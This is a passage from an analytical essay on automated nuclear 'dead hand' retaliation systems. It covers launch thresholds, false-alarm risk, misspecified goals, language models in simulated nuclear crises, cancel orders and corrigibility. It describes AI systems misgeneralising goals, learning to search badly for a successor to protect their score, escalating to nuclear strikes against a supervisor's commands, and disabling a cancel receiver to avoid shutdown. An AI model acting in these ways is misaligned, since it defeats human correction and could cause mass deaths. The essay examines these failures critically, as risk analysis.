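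The limits depend on the false-positive and false-negative rates the designers will tolerate. The upper limit is approximately (1 − false-negative rate) / false-positive rate, and the lower limit is approximately false-negative rate / (1 − false-positive rate).

Suppose the designers accept a false positive in one out of a million cases without an attack, and a false negative in 1 per cent of real attacks. The upper limit is then 0.99 divided by 0.000001, or 990,000. Two independent signals, each 100 times more likely in an attack, bring the total to 10,000, so the system keeps waiting. A third brings it to a million, just enough to launch. Standing down takes much less evidence, as a cautious designer would want. The lower limit is about 0.01, so from the starting point a single signal that is 100 times more likely without an attack is just enough.

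The one-in-a-million limit applies to how often the test reports an attack when there is none, not to the share of launches that are mistaken. On an ordinary day, when the prior probability of an attack is one in a million, three such signals bring the odds of a real attack to about even, so about half the launches ordered on that evidence would be mistakes. In a crisis with a 1 per cent prior, the same three signals make an attack about 99.99 per cent likely. Designers who want to limit mistaken launches therefore have to account for the prior and its uncertainty.

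Dependence between the signals does more harm here than in the earlier example because it undoes two multiplications. Suppose one false signal in ten comes from a fault that also produces the other two. The three together are then only about 1,000 times likelier in an attack, and the false-positive rate is about one in a thousand instead of one in a million. Because the software assumes independence, it would still calculate that they are a million times likelier and stop waiting. Even if only one false signal in 10,000 came from such a fault, the false-positive rate would be double the rate for independent signals.

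Waiting would help if it brought a signal from a source that shares no equipment, software or data with the others, such as a voice on a radio from the city that the system has recorded as destroyed. A fourth or fifth signal would not help if the same fault could produce it too.

Wald's test also has no deadline, so the system would still need a default decision in case the sensors stopped working while the total was between the limits.

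### How certain is certain enough?

The acceptable error rates should depend on how bad each error would be. Let p be the probability that an attack has happened, M the harm of launching at a country that has not attacked, and F the harm of failing to retaliate against one that has. The expected harm of launching is (1 − p) × M, and the expected harm of not launching is p × F. Launching does less expected harm only if p is greater than M ÷ (M + F).

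If a mistaken launch and a failure to retaliate are equally bad, the threshold for launching is a 50 per cent probability that the attack is real. If a mistaken launch is 1,000 times worse, the threshold is about 99.9 per cent, and if it is a million times worse, about 99.9999 per cent. If failing to retaliate does no harm, no amount of evidence justifies launching. That harm, F, depends on what retaliation is worth once deterrence has failed, which sensors cannot measure.

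In the table's ordinary-day case, a threshold of 99.9 per cent rules out a launch even after an independent confirming signal. In the crisis case, the system would launch if its designers had assumed the signals were independent, and hold fire if they had allowed for the shared fault. The sensor readings would be the same either way, so a city's survival would depend on an assumption the designers had made years before.

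Standley and colleagues use similar reasoning. They combine the prior with the losses from acting and not acting to get a critical likelihood ratio, which the evidence must exceed before a state acts. To simplify the mathematics, they set the probability of detecting an attack to one, arguing that most detection systems nearly reach it. That is a poor assumption for a dead hand, which has to work after an attack that may have destroyed its sensors.

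Their test also allows only two choices, to act or not to act, while a delayed system can postpone the decision. Waiting another hour is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents a mistaken launch, multiplied by M, exceeds the chance that it prevents a justified retaliation, multiplied by F. If M is 1,000 times F, a chance of just over 1 in 1,000 of preventing a mistaken launch would justify waiting, even if waiting were certain to end the country's ability to retaliate. A government that valued retaliation more highly would stop waiting sooner.

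Few published models calculate both the probability of an accidental strike and the probability of being unable to respond to an attack. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) proposed a way to calculate both for launching after impact and for three policies of launching earlier. A country could be unable to respond because its command system had malfunctioned or because the attack had destroyed part of its forces. This is the right comparison for a delayed system, though Paté-Cornell and Neu describe their own analysis of which forces would survive as "very crude".

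### Is Winnefeld's remaining risk minuscule?

Winnefeld calls the remaining risk of "decide under attack" minuscule but gives no numbers. The risk is that a false warning is followed by a delayed strike that nobody can cancel. The numbers below are guesses, and they assume the president gives the order because of a false confirmation.

| Event | If the events are unrelated | If one cause can produce all three |
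|---|---|---|
| Serious false alarm | Once in 5 years | Once in 5 years |
| False confirmation persuades the president to order a delayed strike | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Nobody cancels the strike in time | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Mistaken strike | Once in 5 million years | Once in 5,000 years |

If the events are unrelated, "minuscule" is a fair description of the risk. If they are linked, the risk is a thousand times higher, and once in 5,000 years is high for an event that could kill tens of millions of people. One possible link is a hacker who, having faked an attack well enough to convince a president, would have every reason to disable communications next. Another is an accidental nuclear explosion in Washington, which could both appear to confirm an attack and kill the people authorized to cancel the retaliation.

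His comparison with launching at once still holds in the linked case. If cancellation works 99 times in 100, presidents would have to give delayed orders 100 times as often as immediate ones to create the same danger. They would probably give delayed orders more readily because they can cancel them, but a hundredfold increase is hard to believe.

Winnefeld's list of risks omits a false alarm with a convincing false confirmation, which might make a president certain enough to launch immediately. Winnefeld would still allow that, and it would leave no time to cancel. This path skips the third row of the table, so its risk could be far larger than the one Winnefeld calls the "only" risk, depending on how often a convinced president would choose to wait anyway.

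His arithmetic fits the reconstructed dead hand described earlier even less well. Its clock starts only after it has lost contact with everyone who could cancel, so a failed cancellation is part of the situation it was built for rather than a 1-in-10,000 accident. Protection against a mistaken launch has to come from the system's other conditions, mainly the requirement that nuclear weapons have actually exploded.

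Podvig reports that Soviet designers decided an unauthorised launch should be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. No amount of testing could have shown that the finished system met that standard.

### Published estimates

Barrett and colleagues modelled a related danger, inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one country mistakenly concludes it is under attack and fires what it thinks is a counterattack. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, and treated false alarms as random events with a constant average rate. Because they were unsure of nearly every input, they ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

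The false-alarm rates came from American data for 1977 to 1983. Alarms from a single sensor led to between 43 and 255 conferences a year. More serious conferences, which normally required a second sensor, occurred twice a year or not at all. The model assumes that the most likely rate of Russian-American crises is about one every 50 years, and that each lasts between 13 and 30 days.

In the June 2013 preprint, the estimated chance of inadvertent war each year averages 2 per cent, with a median of 0.9 per cent and a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders never believed an alarm in calm times, the average would fall to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent. Crises therefore account for about half the risk, although under the model's assumptions they take up less than 0.2 per cent of the time.

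Under the model's assumptions, the chance that a false alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where y is the average time needed to resolve one. If y were five minutes, about 14 per cent of false alarms would remain unresolved after ten minutes and about 0.25 per cent after thirty. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, so that leaders had as long to decide as they do with land-based missiles, the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. The median for launches during crises alone would fall from 0.3 to 0.03 per cent.

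This is evidence that extra minutes are valuable, but extending the formula to a six-hour delay would be a mistake. The formula would predict that practically no false alarms remain unresolved that long, and Barrett and colleagues say they chose it mainly on mathematical grounds and that it needs checking against data. If even one alarm in 1,000 were of a kind that waiting cannot resolve, almost all the benefit would come in the first 40 minutes, assuming the same five-minute average.

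The weakest input is the chance that a leader would fire on a false alarm. This has never happened, so the model uses a statistical method for events with no recorded occurrences. It counts only one case in which a leader explicitly considered firing, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. With that single case of restraint, the method gives an average launch probability of one in three. Podvig doubts that Boris Yeltsin considered firing while the rocket was in the air. Yet dropping the case would raise the average to one in two, because there would then be no evidence in the model that leaders ever hold back, so the estimate mostly reflects how little is known.

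The model also assumes that Soviet and Russian procedures work like American ones. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions before launching, the model overstates the risk on the Soviet side, at least for the Cold War. The paper describes its estimates of the chance of a crisis and of nuclear terrorism as probably too high, but adds that the model may still understate the total risk because it leaves out many ways things could go wrong.

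The historical record can't establish the annual risk of an inadvertent nuclear war. By one calculation, the 37 years without one from 1975 to 2012 justify rejecting only estimates above 8 per cent a year. Extending the count to 2026 lowers that limit to about 6 per cent. If the true risk had been 2 per cent a year, the chance of getting through those 37 years safely would still have been 47 per cent.

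Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) used NORAD's data to conclude that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. That figure assumes both superpowers are ready to launch on warning, and it leaves out how often such crises happen. Martin Hellman put the chance that deterrence fails for any reason at around 1 per cent a year. Barrett and colleagues note that this roughly matches their median for inadvertent war alone, but the match is weaker support for either figure than it seems, because Hellman's covers every cause. *What Are the Odds* (2018) applies Bayes' rule to three routes to nuclear war and, using prior probabilities its author considers reasonable, estimates the combined probability as "quite high".

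None of these models describes a dead hand that waits for detonations, but one of Barrett's results allows a rough guess of how much waiting would help. According to the median estimate, the usual kinds of false alarm would reach the president about once in 100 years, and a nuclear terrorist attack that looked like an attack by the other country would do so about once in 1,700 years. Waiting for a detonation would remove nearly all the usual false alarms, since they come without explosions, but not those caused by a terrorist bomb. On these figures, waiting would cut dangerous false indications roughly fifteenfold. A longer delay would reduce them further only if it helped someone find out who had set off the bomb.

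If only false indications during crises count, waiting reduces the chance of a mistaken launch several thousandfold. This seems the better figure for a system that a president arms only in a crisis, but it depends on the model's assumption that terrorists do not time their attacks for crises. The paper warns that this assumption may be false. A group that wanted Russia and the United States to destroy each other would wait for a crisis.

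## How could its goal be specified or learned wrongly?

A state builds a dead hand to prevent an attack, but the system acts only after prevention has failed. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand what retaliation should achieve at that point. Even if the system correctly established that an attack had happened, who was responsible and that the leaders were dead, it could still do something its builders would have hated, either because they specified the wrong goal or because it learned a different one in training.

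### Four purposes for retaliation

Official policy does not settle what a dead hand should be for. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), the 2022 US nuclear posture review assigns nuclear weapons three roles: deterring aggression, assuring allies, and achieving American objectives if deterrence fails. A dead hand would perform the last of these, and a president would have to say what the objectives were. In their War on the Rocks article, Lowther and McGiffin want their system to encourage restraint, make de-escalation possible, help limit damage to the United States and carry out the president's chosen response, but these aims can conflict once an attack happens.

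Deterrence is the hardest of these goals to program. A system that always chose whatever would best deter the next attack might keep its missiles in reserve after the first one. If the enemy could predict this, the original threat would be a much weaker deterrent. Designers who want deterrence therefore have to make the system carry out the original threat, whether or not doing so still deters anyone. A broader goal would be worse, because a system programmed to minimise the chance of a nuclear attack, and free to launch at any time, might strike first to prevent one.

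Punishment means harming whoever was responsible, so it requires a judgement about blame and about how much harm is enough. Limiting damage by destroying the attacker's remaining weapons becomes less useful as the attacker fires or moves them, so this goal conflicts with a long delay. The dead leader gave her instruction before she knew what the attack would be like, so even carrying it out, which looks like the simplest goal, may be difficult.

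The table covers three cases in which the explosions are real, the system has identified their source correctly, and nobody with authority is answering. The entries are inferences, and some are open to dispute.

| Objective | Ten warheads hit the capital and some bases | One missile, fired by accident, destroys the capital | The attacker offers a ceasefire during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deter | Fire a little and keep the rest in reserve, or fire everything if that was the threat | Hold fire, since no threat prevents a malfunction | Accept, to prevent further attacks, or refuse, so that nobody profits from striking first and then offering peace |
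| Punish | Fire in proportion to the harm | Hold fire, unless carelessness deserves punishment | Fire, since the offer undoes nothing |
| Limit damage | Fire at the attacker's remaining weapons immediately | Hold fire, since firing invites a real war | Accept, if the offer seems genuine |
| Carry out the leader's instruction | Fire the plan she chose for the nearest case | Fire, unless she made an exception for accidents | Fire, unless she provided for an offer |

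A living president could weigh all four purposes and change her mind as news came in, but software needs the weights beforehand. The weights also affect the launch threshold, because the harm of failing to retaliate, F in the earlier calculation, depends on the purpose. Once the attacker has no weapons left to destroy, F falls to zero if the purpose is to limit damage but stays the same if the purpose is punishment. Two systems with different purposes could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same evidence and the same estimated probability of an attack.

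### One instruction, term by term

If a president gave the instruction "retaliate if the country has been attacked and its leaders are dead", an officer would probably understand it, but a programmer would have to ask what nearly every word means.

"Retaliate" doesn't specify a target, the number of weapons or when to stop. "If" doesn't specify when the conditions must hold. A vice president who is missing when the countdown starts may be found in the fifth hour, so the programmer has to decide whether the system checks again before it fires. "The country" might or might not include a submarine at sea, a base on an ally's soil or a warning satellite.

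The condition "has been attacked" raises the same questions about accidents and conventional strikes as the sensors do. It also never expires. If surviving ministers agree to a truce on the second day, the condition is still true because the attack still happened.

"Its leaders" could mean the president, the legal line of succession, or whoever the survivors are obeying. A state governor who is organising relief and negotiating with the enemy may not be in that line, while an army faction that has seized power may hold valid codes. "Dead" leaves out a president who is unconscious, captured or trapped, although the president who gave the instruction would surely have wanted it to cover those cases.

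### Stand-ins that come true too easily

A machine cannot observe whether leaders are dead or whether an enemy intended to attack, so designers have to replace these conditions with things it can measure. The president's sentence might become: "send the order if at least three nuclear weapons have exploded on national territory within an hour, and nobody on the authorised list has sent a valid message for six hours." Every part of this rule can be true when the president's condition is false.

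The weakest part of the trigger is its use of silence as a proxy for the leaders' death. A president who survives the first strike may stop transmitting so that the enemy cannot find her bunker, and the system will count her silence toward retaliation. A vice president may reach a working radio after the aide carrying her codes has died. Even if she orders the system to stop in plain English, it will still record six hours without a valid message. Both errors can happen when every sensor is working correctly.

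In Lowther and McGiffin's account, Perimeter uses an even cruder stand-in, treating a loss of contact between the leadership and the forces as a sign that an American decapitation strike has succeeded. In the fuller accounts, the system also checks for nuclear explosions and has a crew. If those accounts are right, Soviet designers had seen that a loss of contact alone was very weak evidence of such a strike.

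Designers can add exceptions, but these create new problems. If the system obeys a voice without authenticating it, the enemy can imitate that voice. If any sign of life from a bunker prevents retaliation, a dying officer's open microphone might prevent it. Whether to accept such an exception depends on whether the state is more afraid of retaliating by mistake or of failing to retaliate, and on how much it will weaken the threat of retaliation so that errors can be corrected.

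### Wrong target, too much force, no end

A president can also approve a goal without knowing how a machine will carry it out. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior White House official for arms control, imagines a president approving "option 1A" to destroy China's nuclear forces. Autonomous weapons already in the region would then find and strike each target without further approval. He stresses that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now and places the idea perhaps 30 years ahead. But a dead hand would depend on the same kind of blanket approval, and whoever gave it could no longer narrow it by the time the system acted.

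Even if the system attacks the right country, it might choose the wrong targets. Destroying the enemy's command system, for example, would probably kill the people who could order the enemy's remaining forces to stop. That would punish the enemy but may ruin any chance of limiting damage, so whether it is a mistake depends on the purpose of the retaliation.

Vaddi also mentions mobile missile launchers hidden in forests. If the United States fires a nuclear weapon at one and isn't sure it has hit, it might need to use two or three. A system given a goal such as "destroy the launcher with 90 per cent confidence" would respond to that uncertainty by firing more weapons. If each weapon has an even chance of success, independent of the others, reaching 90 per cent takes four weapons and 99 per cent takes seven. If the system may stop only when satellites confirm the damage, and the satellites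 are gone, it might keep firing until it runs out of weapons. The goal includes nothing about people living near the launcher, so the system has no reason to spare them unless someone adds a limit.

An automated retaliation system needs rules for stopping as well as for starting. Vaddi quotes the American commitment, made in 2022, to keep a human in the loop for decisions to "initiate and terminate nuclear weapons employment", but discussions of dead hands concentrate on initiation. A system that can fire more than once also needs rules for whether a second salvo requires a new attack, how many weapons to keep for the country's future defence, and who has the authority to end the war. If it takes orders only from its own government, nobody may be left to accept a surrender. But a system that also stops in response to enemy offers would let the enemy strike, make an offer and escape retaliation.

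### Written rules and learned dispositions

All these faults can occur in a system that follows its written rules exactly. Engineers can at least read a written rule, argue over what "six hours of silence" would cover, and change it. A system built by machine learning may have no such rule to read. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system behaves acceptably on the examples, and several different dispositions can produce the same acceptable behaviour.

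Suppose that in every training exercise that ends in a launch, the detectors report explosions and the leaders fall silent, while in every exercise that ends with the system standing down, neither happens. At least four rules fit these examples: launch after explosions, launch after silence, launch after both, and launch after either. The designers wanted the system to launch only after both, but they won't find out which rule it has learned until it encounters explosions without silence, or silence without explosions. AI researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system that behaved well in training competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.

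Testers can easily fix this by adding the two missing combinations, but the fix becomes harder as the system takes in more information. Twenty yes-or-no signals have more than a million combinations, and someone has to decide the right response to each before testers can check the system's response against it.

Scoring can also teach the system behavior nobody wanted. If exercises reward it for completing retaliation, finding a living successor in the fifth hour could lower its score, because the successor may cancel. The system might therefore learn to search badly, even if its instructions tell it to make every effort to find one.

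Passing tests is only limited evidence that a system won't launch wrongly. As a rule of thumb, if it passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it launches wrongly less than once in a million cases would therefore take about three million faultless tests. Even then, the result would hold only for situations like those tested. The first real nuclear war would differ from every exercise in ways the designers hadn't anticipated, and the system might have learned to rely on some feature that only exercises have.

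It is also unclear whose intentions a dead hand should match. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a system as aligned, roughly, if and only if it acts as its users or designers intend. The designers of a dead hand may have retired decades ago, and its most important user is dead when it acts. If she would have accepted a ceasefire but never thought to say so, a system that fires follows her instruction but acts against her intention. People usually discover and repair such gaps by correcting the system, which she can no longer do.

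### Would narrow algorithms avoid the problem?

Lowther and McGiffin think their design avoids this danger because each algorithm does one narrow job, such as recognising a missile's heat, and the president has already chosen the responses. They oppose giving a general artificial intelligence any role. They compare their design with the Rational Behavior Model, which the Naval Postgraduate School developed for autonomous vessels. In that model, AI helps interpret sensor data, while the top-level decisions come from plans that people made earlier. They write that a system like this will never turn into Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

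Those who say a narrow system would not become Skynet are largely right. A program that only labels heat signatures has no plans of its own and no means of pursuing them. A system that can choose only from a fixed list of responses also cannot invent a worse one. These are real advantages over using a general-purpose model.

An AI could start a war by mistake without having ambitions of its own. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, make this point about AI that advises leaders, and it applies at least as well to an automated retaliation system. A narrow classifier can learn the wrong feature, just as a general model can. Several classifiers trained on the same simulations may all learn the same wrong feature, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right. Restricting the system to a fixed list of responses doesn't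 help if the list itself contains a bad one.

The matching step could cause the most trouble. In automatic mode the system picks the president's "closest" pre-selected response, but Lowther and McGiffin don't define the term. Suppose the president has chosen one response to an attack with 10 warheads and a much larger one to an attack with 500, and 100 warheads arrive. 100 is closer to 10 by subtraction but closer to 500 by ratio, since it is ten times 10 but only a fifth of 500. An engineer's choice of formula could decide whether millions more people die, and the president might never have heard of it. The system could instead refuse to match an attack that resembles nothing on the list, but it would then need a rule for what to do next.

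The president's choices also go out of date. Three years after she makes them, the enemy may have a new government, or she may have changed her mind without going through the scenarios again. A naval crew can test an autonomous vessel's plan at sea and revise it, but nobody can test a retaliation plan in a real nuclear war and then revise it.

Making the system narrow also removes much of the reason for using AI. The best argument for AI in a delayed system is that it could interpret an unexpected situation when no qualified person was left. Heat-signature classifiers and a list of plans can't do that. A model general enough to recognize that the attack was an accident, or that an unfamiliar voice belongs to a lawful successor, is also general enough to have learned something its designers didn't intend.

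### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The most direct experiments on how general models handle such choices use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of invented nations while another model described the consequences of their actions. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, all five showed statistically significant initial escalation, some of it sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but violent or nuclear actions occurred as rare outliers in most models. In 2025 Xu and colleagues reported similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes made against a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning didn't prevent it.

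The best-known study is *AI Arms and Influence* (King's College London, February 2026), in which Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne used to score them.

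At least one side reached the level that Payne classes as tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, and the level of strategic nuclear threats in 76 per cent. The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level. A game that a model played against itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | Full strategic nuclear war |
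|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading by itself, because Gemini's was the only one of the three full strategic wars that a model chose. The other two, both with GPT-5.2, came from a rule Payne added to imitate accidents. Whenever a player took a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Such accidents happened in 86 per cent of games. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other.

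The 95 per cent figure is a share of games, not of decisions, although Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, describes it as models reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the number to threats, whereas Payne's paper gives 95 per cent both for tactical use and for games in which both sides made nuclear signals. The scoring may also slightly overstate actual use. A threat to destroy cities ranks above a tactical strike on Payne's scale, so a player who only made the threat would count as having passed the level of use. Payne notes three cases of strategic threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

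No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices.

For a dead hand, the most worrying result is how much GPT-5.2's behaviour changed when there was a deadline. In the open-ended games it crossed the tactical threshold only 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against another model. In games that ended at a fixed turn, it crossed the threshold every time. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have judged it restrained. A delayed retaliation system always has a deadline, either the end of its delay or when its batteries run out. Payne cautions that each deadline came with its own scenario, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

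### Did the game ask for escalation?

Critics can find much to object to in Payne's prompts and scoring. In one scenario, the instructions told players that whoever struck first would probably survive and that "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." In another, the side holding more territory on the final turn won everything. A third mentioned the taboo against nuclear weapons and then told the player to consider all options. The more escalatory move generally won territory, and nuclear weapons had an advantage over conventional forces. Threats against cities earned little until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. The published rules count territory and military losses but not civilian deaths.

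Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same prompts and kept their distinctive styles whichever country they played. In one game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. The prompts therefore didn't dictate the outcome, but the games don't measure how often the same models would have used nuclear weapons under neutral instructions. The effect of deadlines also suggests that wording and rules mattered a great deal.

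Another experiment, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), did vary the wording. It asked eight models from American and Chinese developers to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. Each model answered every version of every question five times. No model chose nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose threats much more often, roughly 8 to 22 per cent of the time depending on the model. Three models chose nuclear options more often when added sentences described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The increase was about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM.

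The two studies' results are closer than their headlines make them seem. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. A chance of about 9 per cent per decision would bring that share to the 95 per cent Payne found. The decisions in a real game aren't independent, so this is only a rough comparison, but it shows how a modest risk per decision becomes a high risk over a whole crisis. The risk accumulates in the same way for a system that reconsiders whether to fire every few minutes for six hours.

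Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave inconsistent answers. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. The runs used a setting that allows some randomness, which designers could reduce. That would make a retaliation system more predictable without making its decisions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

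### What the games can show about a retaliation system

A dead hand built on a general model would need instructions, and these experiments are evidence about how such models respond to them. In one of Payne's games, Claude treated a line of background, "this opportunity may not come again", as an "instruction" to press its advantage. An official writing the brief for a dead hand would be tempted to stress that the country's survival depends on the system and that hesitation would invite destruction. Such sentences could make a model more likely to launch, even if the official meant them only as an explanation.

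The games cannot be used to estimate how likely a retaliation system is to fire by mistake. The players acted as living leaders of functioning states, bargaining with an opponent who could answer. None of them had to decide what to do after their own government had been killed, or whether new evidence should stop a pending strike. The benchmark's questions offered no option to wait or ask for more information, which a delay is meant to allow. Jensen and colleagues add that a model set up with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic versions they tested.

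Others doubt that the results reveal much about real crises. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence institute RUSI, accepts that the King's study showed a tendency towards nuclear use in abstract scenarios but finds that it offers limited insight into real escalation. Payne himself told Axios that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", and that he was concerned about models advising human strategists. It is also unclear why the models escalate. Payne thinks they might be imitating Cold War writing that treated tactical weapons as usable, or might lack the fear that restrains people. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states with AI players, and published it under the title *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know*.

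A more relevant experiment would start where these games end. Researchers would tell the model that the capital is gone, nobody is answering and five hours remain. They could then vary one thing at a time: a sign that the launch was accidental, a ceasefire offer, a survivor without codes, or a warning that the batteries are failing. They would still have to decide which answers were correct, and in several of these cases that depends on which of the four purposes retaliation is meant to serve.

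## When does a mistake become irreversible?

A mistaken retaliation does no harm until weapons land in the wrong country, so for some time somebody may still be able to stop it. Who could stop it, and how, changes at every stage. The reconstructed six-hour design handles one kind of accident badly. If a country's own nuclear weapon explodes by accident near its capital and the leaders are dead or cut off, the clock starts although nobody has attacked. Unless something stops it, the system sends its launch order after six hours, and the first submarine-launched warheads land in another country about half an hour later.

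### The cancel order

During those six hours, one authenticated message from a lawful successor would cancel the strike. For the message to work, a successor has to be alive, know that a strike is pending, doubt that it is justified, find a working transmitter, prove who she is, and get through to the system. If each of these six conditions independently had an 80 per cent chance of being met, the cancellation would work only about a quarter of the time.

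The steps would not be truly independent, because the explosion that started the countdown would also damage the means of cancelling it. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, notes that a series of nuclear explosions could disrupt cable, radio and satellite channels. A single accidental explosion near the ground would do much less damage, which is the best reason to think a cancel order might get through in this case.

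The United States already has something similar. During the Cold War, according to Blair, every command post and all the forces kept special codes for ending a nuclear war in the same safes as the launch codes. An order with those codes would have set a definite time for strikes to stop. But if a president had just commanded a launch, Blair wrote in 2018, such an order to stop it "would almost certainly arrive too late", because crews in the missile fields need little more than a minute to complete their checklist.

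A termination order might end a war that lasts for hours, but it cannot arrive in time to stop the first salvo. A six-hour delay before launch would allow enough time, but it would not help a survivor who cannot prove her identity.

### Forged and genuine cancellations

A threat of retaliation is safe only if its owners can cancel it, but it loses credibility if an enemy can cancel it too. An enemy planning a first strike would therefore want to be able to send the cancel order. States look for openings of this kind. *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (Futter, 2016) reported that senior American officials were considering cyberattacks on enemy missiles and command systems.

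The obvious defence is to require more proof before the system accepts a cancellation. Suppose five officials each hold a separate cancel code. If the capital is destroyed, each official has a 30 per cent chance of surviving with the code and a working link. In an ordinary false alarm, when nothing has exploded, each has a 95 per cent chance of getting through. There is a 5 per cent chance that the enemy has stolen any given code. These numbers are illustrative, and the table treats the chances as independent.

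| Codes needed to cancel | Forged cancellation succeeds | Genuine one fails, capital destroyed | Genuine one fails, nothing destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 23% | 17% | Almost never |
| Any two | 2% | 53% | Almost never |
| Any three | 0.1% | 84% | 0.1% |
| All five | Almost never | 99.8% | 23% |

The last column applies to Winnefeld's "decide under attack", where requiring three codes works very well. The third column applies to a dead hand, because its clock runs only after contact has failed. Requiring three codes instead of one makes forgery about 200 times less likely to succeed, but it also leaves survivors who want to stop the strike unable to do so five times out of six.

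Better engineering can improve this trade-off. Requiring any five codes from 20 officials in scattered places would work far better than requiring three out of five. A forgery would succeed about 0.3 per cent of the time, but survivors trying to cancel a mistaken strike would still fail about 24 per cent of the time.

It also depends heavily on the thefts being independent. Christopher Cooke, a deputy commander in the Titan II missile force, gave the Soviet Union information about launch codes and attack options. Blair writes that the damage went far beyond the Titan II because the entire nuclear force used the same codes. Cooke had also compromised the word that marked every order to carry out the main war plan. A traitor with similar access to the cancel codes might obtain all 20 at once.

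### What a valid code does not prove

Even with perfect codes, a successor might be unable to cancel a retaliation. Blair explains that in the American system the command centres hold the unlock and launch codes, and the president's card only proves his identity to them. If a dead hand worked the same way, a successor with a card and a telephone could do nothing until she reached a surviving centre. Giving every successor her own cancel code would avoid this, but she could lose it or an enemy could take it.

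Suppose two people have valid codes. The Speaker of the House, in a bunker, believes that the president and vice president are dead and tells the system to continue. The vice president turns up at an airfield and cancels. A system that obeys whoever ranks higher must establish who is alive, which it has just failed to do. If the system follows the latest message, two rivals can overrule each other until the deadline. Letting any cancellation override any instruction to continue is the safest rule against a mistaken strike, but an enemy could then prevent retaliation by capturing or persuading only one person with a valid code.

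An injured president raises a similar problem. Under the 25th Amendment to the US Constitution, the vice president can take over from a president who is unable to serve if a majority of the cabinet agrees in writing and the letter reaches the leaders of Congress. Blair thinks this process would probably be too slow for a launch decision made in minutes. Six hours might be enough on a normal working day, but after an attack much of the cabinet could be dead.

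Coercion is even harder to handle, because a code can identify the sender of a message without showing whether she sent it freely. Designers could give each official a duress code, which looks like a cancellation but tells the system to ignore the order. That would deal with a president held at gunpoint. But suppose an enemy has destroyed five cities and threatens to destroy five more unless she cancels the retaliation. She is under duress, but canceling may also be her wisest choice. Governments usually surrender or accept a truce because they fear something worse, so a system that refused every cancellation made under threat would refuse most real decisions to end a nuclear war.

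### Can a committed machine accept correction?

AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets authorised people change it, stop it or switch it off, and does not resist or work around them. A simple timer is corrigible if a valid cancel order cuts its power. Corrigibility is harder to guarantee when an AI has to judge whether a doubtful cancel order is genuine, because a system trained to carry out retaliation may have learned to find reasons to treat the order as fake.

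*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues, examines why it is hard to build a goal-pursuing machine that lets people correct it or shut it down. A machine that scores well by finishing its task has a reason to stop people from pressing its off-switch, because being shut down would lower its score. One proposed repair adjusts the scoring so that the machine expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the switch. This removes its reason to obstruct people but gives it no reason to keep the switch working. If a dead hand built this way ran short of power, it might turn off the receiver for cancel orders to save its battery for the launch transmitter.

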